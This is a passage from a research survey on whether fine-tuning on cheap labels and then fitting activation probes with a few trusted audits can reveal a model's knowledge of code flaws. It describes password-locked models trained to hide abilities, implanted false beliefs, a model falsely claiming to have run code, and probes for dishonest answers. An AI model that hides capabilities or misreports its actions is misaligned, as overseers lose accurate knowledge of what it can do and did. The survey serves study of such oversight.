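The sum is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who has the inputs and an identical copy of the model, and who updates that copy in the same way after each label. Some labels stay hard to predict even after training, so some of these bits would still be needed, and the subtraction removes them.

Two imaginary models, trained on five examples each, show the difference:

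| Example | Model A: probability of the correct label | Model A: loss (bits) | Model B: probability of the correct label | Model B: loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.5 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.322 | 0.5 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.152 | 0.6 | 0.737 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.152 | 0.7 | 0.515 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.152 | 0.8 | 0.322 |
| Sum | | 1.778 | | 3.574 |

Suppose both models end with a loss of 0.152 bits on new examples. Five times that is 0.760, so the EDL is 1.018 bits for model A and 2.814 bits for model B. The models performed equally badly at the start and equally well at the end, but model B needed almost three times as much information from its labels. Model A looks more like a model that already had the skill and only needed to identify the task.

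Donoway and colleagues prove that random labels give an expected EDL of zero if memorising them leaves the test loss unchanged. For example, if a coin flip decides each label and the model keeps predicting 50%, encoding five labels takes 5 bits. The final model still loses 1 bit on each new example, so the EDL is 5 − 5 × 1 = 0. A model that memorises random labels may instead become overconfident. If it gives 90% to one answer on every new question and is wrong half the time, its average test loss is about 1.74 bits and the EDL is about 5 − 5 × 1.74 = −3.7. A clearly positive EDL therefore means that the labels contained something the model could learn and apply to new examples.

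Revealing knowledge a model already has should take few bits. If pretraining left a model with eight plausible ideas of what "safe" might mean here, three well-chosen yes-or-no labels could pick out one, since each can halve the list. Teaching a skill usually requires examples of every part of it. If there were 20 equally common kinds of flaw and the model had to see each at least once, it would need about 72 randomly chosen flawed programs on average. Donoway and colleagues use a similar calculation to argue that teaching follows a recognisable pattern, in which examples become more informative as the model approaches full coverage and less informative after that.

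For cheap labels, though, a low EDL would be ambiguous. If reviewers approve tidy code and the model already represents tidiness, it would need only a handful of reviews to predict the rest. The EDL would be tiny, but training would have revealed only the model's representation of tidiness. EDL is also based on how well a model predicts labels, and Donoway and colleagues state that it doesn't refer to information in the model's representations. It depends on the learning rate and other training choices too, so comparing models A and B is fair only if both were trained with the same procedure.

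### How little training it takes

Experiments support the idea that fine-tuning often reveals knowledge a model already has. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) limited how many of a model's parameters could change. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to 50% of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. A hundred parameters stored at 16 bits each hold at most 200 bytes, so most of the ability must already have been in the other parameters.

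*Bits That Count* (2026) measured EDL directly on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. When a model already had a capability, a few bits from a single example were often enough to bring out much of its best performance. Teaching a model a new capability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information. The study also varied whether models had relevant prior knowledge, and found that this knowledge caused the difference.

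These are strong results about what models output, but they explain less of the rise from 72% to 78% than they might seem to. Part of what a base model gains from a little fine-tuning is the right answer format or a better threshold, like the one Villuri and colleagues' model needed. A probe has its own threshold and doesn't need the model to answer in any format. Burns and colleagues fitted a new probe both before and after training, so a better format or threshold can't account for the six points, and something in the activations must have changed.

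Limiting the number of trained parameters may still be a useful precaution. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a random fraction of the weights in a low-rank adapter on examples of a behaviour, then compared the result with training the whole adapter. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it had no means of doing so. With 5% of the adapter's weights trained, it reached 64% of the full score for that behaviour, but 0% for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, which an extensive search for prompts had never produced. Training all the weights no longer separated the first behaviour from the other two. A small update may therefore bring out only what is already in the model, while a large one can also teach it new behaviours. Kane and colleagues studied behavioural tendencies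 and didn't establish how often the method gives false alarms, so their result is only a promising analogy for knowledge.

### Password-locked models

Before anyone could measure in bits how much knowledge training adds, researchers experimented on models whose abilities they had deliberately hidden. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to do their best when a prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then fine-tuned the locked models without the password to see how much of the ability would return.

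On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration often restored most of the lost performance. Multiple-choice exam questions required a few hundred demonstrations. A choice of one answer from four carries at most 2 bits, so each example contains much less information about what the model should do. The yes-or-no labels in the two-step proposal carry at most 1 bit each.

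Training on one subject often restored performance on others. Biology examples can't teach a model law, so improvement on the law questions is good evidence that the training reveals knowledge the model already had. Performance on other subjects still improved to a fair extent when each subject had its own password, although the locks were weaker in that case.

The results with poor demonstrations matter most for cheap oversight. Locked models trained on demonstrations from Llama-7B, a weaker model, outperformed it but often stayed far below their own performance with the password, and more demonstrations didn't close the gap. Their outputs therefore showed only part of what they could do. Greenblatt and colleagues didn't fit probes, which might have detected the rest.

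They also point out that the abilities they hid were probably easier to find than naturally hidden ones, because they had trained the models to use those abilities whenever the password appeared. In a toy task, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked by later fine-tuning.

### Facts the model did not have

Fine-tuning can also add knowledge. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 800 medical terms and their catalogue codes, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. They counted a code as latent knowledge if it appeared at least once in 50 random samples from the model before this training.

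After 20 passes through the data, the model had learned 98.4% of the codes in the latent group and 69.7% of the others. The latent codes took 2.9 passes on average, and the others took 11.4. Speed therefore gives some indication of whether training is revealing knowledge or adding it, and the difference remained when Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi adjusted for how common each term and code was in the medical literature. But with enough repetition, the model also learned most of the facts it had apparently not known.

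The sampling test could also have missed some knowledge, since Gekhman and colleagues' probe identified answers that never appeared in 1,000 samples. Some of the codes in the second group may therefore have been in the model, which would make the true contrast larger.

A further experiment used codes from a second catalogue and left half of them out of training. Of 379 left-out codes that the model had initially got wrong, it got only 5.8% right at some point during training, and these were more often ones it had shown signs of knowing. The low rate makes sense for arbitrary facts, because knowing one code helps very little in working out another. So if a probe improves on arbitrary facts that were absent from training, the training is unlikely to have taught them. When judging whether programs are safe, however, a model can learn a general rule from some programs and apply it to others,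 so training could have either revealed or added the knowledge behind an improvement on new programs.

### Training can change what a truth probe reads

Training can also give a model false beliefs that a probe classifies as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time. For each fact, a language model wrote a large, varied set of documents that took the fact for granted, including news articles and textbook passages. The researchers then trained Llama on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

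One false fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test how deeply the training had implanted such facts, Slocum and colleagues set tasks that depended on them indirectly, such as writing software for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The trained models usually applied the false facts. They also tended to defend these facts in arguments and when told that their recent training had included something false. Linear probes showed that the models often represented implanted claims much as they represented true statements.

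The method worked less well for claims that contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used this law in physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The probes could distinguish these claims from genuine knowledge. They could also distinguish false facts that Slocum and colleagues told a model without this training to accept, even though the model then acted on them.

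This result is a problem for a probe fitted after the model has been trained on systematically wrong labels. If the model has come to believe what the reviewers believe, even a probe that reads its beliefs perfectly will reproduce their mistakes. But the result came from training on forty thousand documents written to support one claim in many ways. That should change a model's beliefs more than a brief run on yes-or-no ratings, which don't include a reason why a program is safe. Someone would need to test this on ratings before relying on it.

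Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, found that training of this kind can also disturb beliefs that the documents never mention. They fitted truth probes to unmodified models using ordinary factual statements, then applied them to statements that some person, company or thing exists. After training on documents about invented organisations and behaviours, the probe's AUROC for separating real things from fictional ones fell from 0.84 to 0.65 on Qwen3-14B, but only from 0.84 to 0.82 on Llama-3.3-70B.

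The fall on Qwen may have happened because the model itself had become confused about what was real, rather than because the probe had stopped working. When Nutter and colleagues asked the models directly about the same names, the trained Qwen models gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%. Llama's answers became confused too, with the average gap between real and fictional things shrinking from 87 to 50 percentage points, but the old probe still ranked them almost as well as before. Llama's activations apparently still separated real from fictional things even though its answers did so less well, which is the situation the two-step proposal is meant for.

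Nutter and colleagues propose training the adapter on the base model and then adding it to the instruction-tuned version. With this "grafting", AUROC on Qwen fell only to 0.75. Grafting might be worth trying for the first step of the proposal, though it also weakened some of the behaviours they wanted to implant.

Training can change a model's activations without changing its beliefs. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that training on a narrow topic biases a model's activations strongly enough to reveal the topic. If this bias added the same vector c to the activations h for every input, a probe's score would change from w·h + b to w·h + w·c + b. The AUROC would stay the same, but a threshold set before training could be badly wrong.

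### Old probes on new models

Early research on how fine-tuning changes representations mostly studied BERT, a text-analysis model from 2018, and its relatives. Merchant and colleagues, in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020), found that fine-tuning mainly changed the upper layers and left most linguistic information in place. Mosbach and colleagues (2020) found that fine-tuning could make probes for linguistic properties better or worse, depending on the model and the task. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, found that it pushed examples with different labels further apart while largely preserving their original arrangement. These results are all consistent with fine-tuning mostly adjusting existing representations, but they concern grammar and sentence meaning in small models.

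The most direct recent test is in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026). Tsatsos fitted probes for harmful requests to four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. He then applied them unchanged to two successors of each base model, the developer's own chat model and a distilled model. DeepSeek had made the distilled models by fine-tuning the base models on 800,000 samples curated with a stronger reasoning model.

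The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17° to 35°, yet the old probes worked about as well as before. Their AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on the kind of prompts they were fitted to, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on prompts from another source. If rotation were the only change and the two groups formed equal round clouds, a 30° rotation would leave cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation between them. The old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation on the distilled models, so some of the rotation was probably in directions that don't affect the probes' scores.

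Thresholds were less stable. On the second set of prompts, the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded alarming to the base models, and 38% to 68% of those to the distilled models. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) tried to move probes between different models without new labels and found that difference-in-means probes transferred best, matching or beating logistic regression.

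The study by Tsatsos also shows how to divide a gain in accuracy. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the base probe had an AUROC of 0.899. The same probe reached 0.926 on the chat model, and a newly fitted probe reached 0.951. The original direction therefore captured about half of the total gain, and the other half required a new direction. Nobody has reported the equivalent figures for the 72% and 78% probes.

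A gain in accuracy along the old direction suggests that the model still represents the concept in roughly the same way, but it doesn't show that the model had the knowledge before training. Slocum and colleagues implanted false facts that were new to the model, and training could still make the model represent them like true ones.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compares six base models with their post-trained versions and gives a clear example of training revealing knowledge rather than adding it. Probes distinguished true from false statements almost perfectly in every model, with or without a negation, but several base models didn't use this information in their answers until they were post-trained.

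Laubrock then added 2,000 correctly labelled examples to a model's fine-tuning data, each asking whether a person or an AI had written a news text. The model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages but became systematically reversed on chat messages, where they followed a probe that Laubrock had fitted to news texts in the base model. Training barely changed the probes' readings of the texts. The labels seem to have connected the answer to a direction already in the model, which happened to point the wrong way for chats.

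### Controls on the training step

The simplest control is to shuffle the cheap labels. The model is trained on the same programs with the same proportion of "safe" labels, but the labels no longer match the programs. If a probe fitted afterwards with trusted labels improves as much as it did without shuffling, the cheap labels taught the model nothing about safety, and exposure to the text probably caused the improvement. If the improvement disappears, the training could still have either revealed knowledge or added it, because a model needs informative labels both to find a concept it already knows and to learn a new one.

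Burns and colleagues didn't report a shuffled-label run, and Donoway and colleagues derive their zero in a theorem about predictions. Ketha and Ramaswamy did train on entirely random labels, but their image networks had no earlier knowledge to reveal. The closest result from language models comes from Greenblatt and colleagues, who fine-tuned locked models on answers from the weak model that the locked models already imitated. Correctness rose slightly on two of the four tasks, though these answers should have given the models no new information. Small gains after fine-tuning can evidently come from the training process itself.

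The second control is to train for the same number of steps on an unrelated task, such as judging film reviews, and then fit the code-safety probe. The distilled models come close to this control because they were trained on a stronger model's answers, not on labels for harmful requests. New harmfulness probes still had an AUROC 0.003 to 0.026 higher on the distilled models than on the base models. That gain is small, but so is a six-point rise in accuracy, and part of that rise might have appeared after training on almost anything.

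Researchers have applied the old probe to the new model for harmful requests and for whether things exist, with the mixed results above. This check takes almost no work, so anyone who tries the two-step proposal should do it.

Testing facts that the base model lacks comes closest to showing whether the training reveals knowledge or adds it. One could invent facts, include them among the cheap labels, and compare the probe's gain on them with its gain on facts the model probably knew. A similar gain on both would mean that the training readily adds knowledge. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi made this comparison for recall, and *Bits That Count* made a similar one for task performance, but neither study trained a model on cheap labels and then fitted a probe with trusted ones.

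For code, the most informative programs would be ones with a flaw that every reviewer missed. They are all labelled "safe", so the model can't have learned to recognise that flaw from the labels, except perhaps by learning about similar flaws. If the probe gets better at finding it after training, the knowledge almost certainly came from the model. Burns and colleagues could have made a version of this comparison by reporting the probe's gain separately for questions the weak supervisor got wrong, but they published only the average.

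## How many trusted labels a probe needs

The proposal's third claim is that a few trusted labels are enough to locate the answer in the activations. Unless the activation vectors line up in some unusual way, a linear probe on Llama-3-8B can perfectly separate up to 4,097 examples, whatever their labels. If an auditor labelled 50 programs by tossing a coin, a probe could still match every label. Accuracy on the examples used for fitting is therefore no evidence that the probe has found the answer.

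### Fitting a direction to few examples

A penalty on large weights narrows the choice of probes. Penalised logistic regression minimises

Σ log(1 + e^(−yᵢ(w·hᵢ + b))) + λ‖w‖²

where yᵢ is +1 for a flawed program and −1 for a sound one, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If flawed and sound programs lie far apart along some direction, small weights are enough to separate them. Accidental patterns usually involve small differences, which need large weights, so the penalty steers the probe away from them. This helps only if the concept is prominent in the activations.

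Difference in means is more restrictive, because it doesn't search for a combination of entries that fits the labels. It still has to estimate 4,096 averages from a few examples, and the errors add up. Suppose one entry of the activations averages +a for flawed programs and −a for sound ones, the other entries carry no information, and all d entries have independent noise of standard deviation 1. With n labels, half of each kind, the probe's expected accuracy on new programs is approximately

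Φ(a² / √(a² + d/n))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. The term d/n comes from the estimation errors. The table uses the two separations from the earlier toy example, in which training on cheap labels raised a from 0.5 to 1.5:

| Labels and dimensions | Accuracy with a = 0.5 | Accuracy with a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 labels, 4,096 dimensions | 51% | 60% |
| 1,000 labels, 4,096 dimensions | 55% | 81% |
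| 50 labels, 100 dimensions | 57% | 86% |
| Unlimited labels | 69% | 93% |

When estimation error dominates, the number of labels needed for a given accuracy falls as the fourth power of the separation a, so tripling a cuts the number of labels by a factor of about 81. This is probably the best statistical argument for the first step of the proposal, because if training on cheap labels makes the concept more prominent, it should also greatly reduce the number of audits needed to find it.

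Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the effective number of dimensions is usually well below 4,096. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) relies on this for a model whose activation vectors have 2,304 entries, more than the number of examples used to train the probe. When it adjusts a difference-in-means probe for entries that vary together, it keeps only the 200 directions in which the activations vary most. This could miss a faint concept that lies mostly outside those directions.

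The choice between the two fitting methods often makes little difference. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compared them on medical questions and found small differences, except in one style of writing, where difference in means scored 0.070 AUROC higher on average.

### What a small test can establish

Suppose the developers hold back 50 more audited programs and the probe classifies 45 of them correctly. The 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 79% to 96%. A probe at the bottom of that range makes about five times as many mistakes as one at the top.

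Comparing two probes is harder still. Burns and colleagues' probe improved from 72% to 78% after weak-label training. If two probes with those accuracies were tested on separate sets of 50 questions, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of 8.6 points, which is larger than the improvement. Each probe would need about 400 questions before a six-point difference reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. Testing both on the same questions would reduce that number, because some questions are hard for both.

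Cross-validation avoids setting aside a separate test set. With 50 labeled programs, leave-one-out cross-validation fits the probe to 49, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this until every program has served as the test. This uses the labels efficiently, but the estimate can be very noisy. *Scientific knowledge is possible with small-sample classification* illustrates this with gene measurements from 295 breast cancer patients. In each of 10,000 repetitions, a classifier learned from 50 patients, and leave-one-out cross-validation on the same 50 estimated its error. The remaining patients provided a more accurate measure of that error. The two figures were almost unrelated, so the cross-validation estimate did little to distinguish good classifiers from bad ones.

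Choosing the layer with the best test score also inflates that score. Suppose a probe on each of Llama's 32 layers has a true accuracy of 80%. With 50 test programs, each measured score has a standard error of 5.7 points. If the layers' errors were independent, the best of the 32 scores would average about 91%. Neighbouring layers compute similar things and make similar mistakes, so the real inflation should be smaller.

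*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (Jeon, Cho and Suh, 2026) measured this inflation in networks trained on recordings of brain activity. Choosing the layer by its test score rather than its score on separate validation data raised the reported result by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst of 36 cases.

The standard remedy is nested cross-validation. An inner loop chooses the layer and other settings using only part of the data, and an outer loop tests the result on examples not used in that choice. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, studied the problem with random data in which the two classes did not differ, so any apparent success had to come from the selection. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), nesting made little difference for language models. Ordinary cross-validation gave an AUROC 0.005 higher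 than nested cross-validation for Qwen2-7B and 0.026 lower for GPT-2-Large. But that comparison varied the number of dimensions the classifier used, not the layer, so it provides only limited reassurance about choosing a layer.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) selects its layer by cross-validation on the training data and then tests the probe on other datasets. Someone with only 50 audits might do better to fix a middle layer in advance. Using the reviewers' cheap labels to choose the layer would use no audits, but it could favour the layer where the reviewers' mistakes are easiest to predict.

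### Dividing a budget between cheap and trusted labels

Mallen and Belrose tested how best to split a labelling budget between cheap and trusted labels, using a procedure close to the two-step proposal. They used a low-rank adapter to fine-tune Llama-3-8B on cheap labels, then fine-tuned it further on trusted ones. The tasks were yes-or-no versions of standard language datasets. They stopped each stage when validation performance stopped improving, and counted the validation labels towards the budget.

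When trusted labels cost $1 and cheap ones cost $0.10, the best strategy depended on the budget. Up to about $64, buying only cheap labels worked best, because the budget couldn't cover enough labels of either kind to finish training, and cheap ones improved the model more per dollar. Between roughly $256 and $1,024, a mixture worked best, because the model could learn most of what it could from cheap labels, after which trusted labels were worth their higher price. Larger budgets bought enough trusted labels to almost finish training, and cheap ones no longer helped.

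The table gives average accuracy on three datasets. The percentage in brackets is the share of labels that were cheap in the best mixture.

| Method | $17 | $65 | $257 | $1,025 | $4,097 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage fine-tuning | 60% (100%) | 70% (100%) | 77% (90%) | 82% (30%) | 87% (0%) |
| The same, with two worked examples in each prompt | 63% (100%) | 75% (100%) | 77% (90%) | 84% (30%) | 88% (0%) |
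| The same, with a reward for confidence | 59% (100%) | 69% (100%) | 76% (90%) | 82% (90%) | 86% (0%) |
| The same, buying trusted labels where the model is least certain | 60% (100%) | 70% (100%) | 79% (90%) | 82% (90%) | 87% (0%) |
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 58% (100%) | 58% (100%) | 58% (100%) | 58% (100%) | 58% (100%) |

Most of these averages have a standard deviation of one to three points across repeated runs, so many of the differences between methods are too small to interpret. The effect of budget is much clearer. A 90% share at $257 means about 135 trusted labels and 1,200 cheap ones, which is already more audits than the proposal is meant to need.

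At these prices, 10,000 hurried reviews and 50 audits would cost $1,050. For about the same money, the best mixture for plain two-stage fine-tuning was roughly 1,000 trusted labels and 400 cheap ones. But a security audit may well cost a hundred times as much as a quick rating, which would favour cheap labels more. When Mallen and Belrose priced cheap labels at $0.01 each, $17 of cheap labels alone was enough for 75% accuracy with worked examples in the prompt. At $0.50 each, plain two-stage fine-tuning reached only 63% with $257.

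Larger models needed fewer trusted labels. On multiple-choice exam questions, 256 or even 1,024 trusted examples did not reliably bring out what Llama-3-8B knew, but they brought out most of what Llama-3-70B knew. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with 10 examples, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because GPT-4o-mini had already been trained to answer questions and kept its original output layer, while the Llama models started with a new one. All three models are now old. If the trend has continued, current models may need very few labels for ordinary questions, though exam questions are much more familiar to them than undiscovered flaws in code.

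These experiments fine-tune the model in the second stage instead of training a probe, so their label counts don't carry over directly. Training a probe adjusts only 4,097 numbers and leaves the model unchanged, so a probe could be more accurate than a fine-tuned model with 50 labels and less accurate with 5,000. The general tradeoffs should carry over better. Trusted labels become more valuable once the model has learned what it can from cheap ones, and the best mixture depends on price, model size and the accuracy of the cheap labels. With a better labeller of 4 billion parameters, training on cheap labels alone achieved more, and adding trusted labels had a smaller advantage.

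### Using a probe to label more data

Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, compared a probe with fine-tuning on the same 500 labels. Both methods used Qwen3-0.6B to predict which of two chatbot replies annotators had preferred. People annotated the first of the three datasets, and a language model annotated the other two. The probe was 57.7%, 75.3% and 62.1% accurate on the three datasets, while a classifier fine-tuned with a low-rank adapter was 56.5%, 85.5% and 57.2% accurate. Neither method was consistently better, so it is still unclear whether probing is preferable to fine-tuning with 500 labels.

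They then used the probe to label up to 50,000 more pairs and trained the model on the results. This reverses the two-step proposal, since the trusted labels come first and the probe produces the cheap ones. Four of the five models gave better replies when trained this way than when trained directly on the original 500 labels. With Qwen3-14B, for example, another language model acting as judge preferred the probe-trained version 47% of the time and the directly trained version 29%, with ties in the rest. Direct training overtook the probe method at somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 true labels. In this setting, then, spreading 500 labels with a probe worked about as well as training directly on two to five times as many.

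Fitting the probe to more than 500 examples brought little further gain. Developers with 50 audits could try a similar extra step, using their probe to correct the hurried reviews and then retraining the model. But if the probe had learned to detect tidiness, this would mislabel thousands of programs in the same way and make the error harder to remove.

### When flawed programs are scarce

Flaws are usually rare, so 50 randomly chosen audits might contain only one or two. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested probes in this situation in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, originally a 2025 workshop paper. They trained each probe on 1 to 10 positive examples, with either the same number of negatives or every negative available. One task was to recognise spam emails from the activations of Gemma-2-9B, with 1,750 legitimate emails available as negatives. The other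 was to recognise when Llama-3.3-70B gave a dishonest answer under pressure, with 340 negatives available.

The extra negatives raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. When the probe was limited to wrongly flagging 1% of negatives, they also raised recall, the share of positives it caught, by 9.3 percentage points on spam and 3.4 on dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the AUROC gains almost disappeared.

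More negatives should help a difference-in-means probe, but only up to a limit. With n₊ positives and n₋ negatives, the variance of the error in each entry of w is proportional to 1/n₊ + 1/n₋. This sum is 0.4 with five of each, and just over 0.2 with five positives and 1,750 negatives, about the same as with ten of each. If this holds, adding negatives to a balanced set can at most halve the variance, which is the same reduction as doubling both classes.

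Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write new spam from the real examples. Doubling the number of positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 10.4 points, about as much as doubling the real ones. At ten or twenty times the original number, performance fell, probably because the probe began to learn the language model's style. Realistic examples of a poorly understood flaw would be much harder to generate than spam.

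The benefit was less reliable on new kinds of data. On spam text messages, the extra negatives raised the email probes' AUROC by 0.012 but reduced their recall by 3.1 points. With 50 to 150 positives, both measures got worse.

These results are encouraging, but the tests were easier than the code audits in two ways. First, Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only emails that the model already classified correctly when asked, and only questions it answered correctly without pressure. Second, they averaged the main results over the five types of probe with the highest AUROC, and a developer with three known flaws wouldn't have enough data to identify those types. However, they fixed each probe's settings in advance, so they didn't use scarce positives for tuning.

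Negatives also take no work to collect in the spam task, whereas confirming that a program is sound requires an audit. If only 2% of programs have flaws, one could use 1,000 unaudited programs as negatives, and about 20 would be mislabelled. With difference in means, these random errors would shorten the probe vector w by about 2% without changing its expected direction. This seems well worth trying if the unaudited programs come from the same source as the known flawed ones. Otherwise the probe could learn to recognise the source.

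### More elaborate probes and better-chosen labels

A probe can also cope with few labels by searching among a small set of meaningful features instead of thousands of raw activations. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many features in the dictionary correspond to recognisable concepts. If one feature already represented "security flaw", a few labels might be enough to find it.

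*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no tasks with between 2 and 1,024 training examples. The study tried several kinds of probe and kept the one that did best on validation data. Adding sparse-autoencoder probes to the options did not improve average performance at any number of examples, although they won on some individual tasks. Sparse-autoencoder probes also tended to do worse than ordinary logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. One feature identified sentences containing "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French. It mostly responded to the English words rather than the concept it appeared to represent.

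Choosing which examples to label may be more useful. Last-layer retraining, which Kirichenko and colleagues used to correct for spurious features in the bird pictures, originally required a balanced set of examples. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) found that much of the benefit comes from only a few of the examples that are hardest for the original network. Across four datasets, the first quarter of these examples produced an average of 67% of the total improvement.

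They also found a way to look for such examples without knowing the spurious feature. They compared the fully trained network with a copy saved earlier in training and requested labels where the two disagreed most. With as few as 20 requested labels, and never more than 3% of those available, they fine-tuned the last layer and measured accuracy on the worst group:

| Task | Ordinary training on balanced classes | Labels chosen by disagreement | Balanced set with known groups |
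|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.9% | 93.0% | 92.4% |
| Hair colour in photographs | 67.2% | 83.9% | 87.0% |
| Toxic comments | 61.4% | 79.1% | 81.8% |
| Logical relation between sentences | 69.2% | 70.7% | 70.8% |

Randomly chosen labels also did well on average, though results varied more between runs. LaBonte and colleagues also used a small validation set with known groups to choose their settings, so they needed more than 20 labels in total. The method would fit easily into the two-step proposal, since the first step can save an early copy of the model without requiring more labels. Auditing the programs on which the two copies disagree might turn up more of the tidy but flawed ones than a random sample would, though it would miss flaws that neither copy detects.

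### Too few labels or the wrong ones

The number of labels a probe needs also depends on how many kinds of case the concept covers. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes for three concepts on 10 to 590 conversations written by language models. The concepts were whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm someone, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Each concept covered four to six kinds of conversation.

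For the first two concepts, a typical probe made half of its eventual improvement with about 22 examples, but for instruction-following it needed 164. When tested on a single kind of conversation, a probe for any of the concepts needed only about 7 to 11 examples of that kind. Instruction-following needed more overall because, while examples of one kind of high-stakes situation helped the probe recognize other kinds, examples of one kind of disobeyed instruction helped much less with other disobeyed instructions.

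Checkervarty proposes a rough rule for how many times more examples a varied set needs than a single kind:

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

K is the number of kinds, and T is the AUROC of a probe fitted to one kind and tested on the others. R is 1 when T is 1, because one kind covers everything, and equals K when T is 0.5, because nothing transfers. Suppose there are 20 kinds of code flaw and each needs about 10 examples. If T is 0.95, R is 2.9 and about 29 examples would achieve half of the possible improvement. If T is 0.6, R is 16.2 and it would take about 162 examples. These figures are only illustrations, because the rule was usually accurate to within a factor of two or three in Checkervarty's data, which never had more than six kinds. They may also be too low, because Checkervarty used a separate set of several hundred or more labelled conversations to decide when to stop training each probe.

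If one kind of flaw is merely uncommon, more audits will eventually include it. A kind that makes up 2% of flaws has a 60% chance of being absent from a random sample of 25 flawed programs, but only a 5% chance with a sample of 150. But if specialists can recognise only the easy flaws, even 5,000 audits will contain no correctly labelled examples of the others.

Testing on held-back audits wouldn't reveal the gap either, because the same flaws would be missing or mislabelled there too. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) points out that nested cross-validation can't correct for an unrepresentative sample or wrong labels. How much a probe's performance suffers when one kind of example is left out depends on the concept. When Checkervarty fitted probes to real conversations but removed every example of the kind used for testing, the probes still achieved 95% of the usual improvement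 for high-stakes situations and 76% for harmful replies, but only 51% for instruction-following. Code flaws may well be closer to instruction-following, since a swapped file and a miscalculated memory address have little in common on the surface. Whether the audits of easy flaws are enough then depends on how well a truth probe transfers from easy questions to hard ones.

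## Whether a probe reads the concept or learns the task

Even if 50 audits were enough to train an accurate probe, there could be two explanations for its accuracy. The model's activations may already separate flawed programs from sound ones, so that the probe only has to find the direction that separates them. Or the activations may encode little more than basic features of a program, such as which functions it calls, and the probe may have learned from its labels which functions tend to accompany flaws. In that case the probe has learned the task, and its accuracy is poor evidence that the model represents whether a program is flawed.

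Testing on new examples catches the crudest version of this problem. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), 591 nonlinear probes had the right answer among their top ten predictions at least 95% of the time on their training data. On new data, 426 of them did so less than 10% of the time.

An ordinary test can miss subtler learning by the probe, because test examples often share words or names with training examples. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) fitted probes to untrained language models with random weights to identify the larger of two numbers. The probes scored 0.86 to 0.89, where guessing gives about 0.5. No pair of numbers appeared in both the training and test data, but individual numbers did. A linear probe can learn a value for each number from the labels, then subtract the second number's value from the first's. The probe would then be doing the comparison itself, using the network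 only to identify which numbers were present.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, which means labelling each word in a newspaper sentence with one of 45 tags, such as adverb or plural noun. The probes read activations from ELMo, a text model from 2018. A control task for these probes works as follows:

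1. Draw a random tag for every distinct word in the vocabulary, choosing common tags more often. "Dog" might become an adverb.
2. Give every occurrence of a word its random tag, whatever the sentence.
3. Train a probe of the same design on the same activations to predict the random tags, and test it on new sentences.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy of the probe trained on real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

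To predict the random tags, the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag, because the grammatical information in ELMo's representations doesn't help. The probe can still succeed on new sentences because words from the training data recur in them.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
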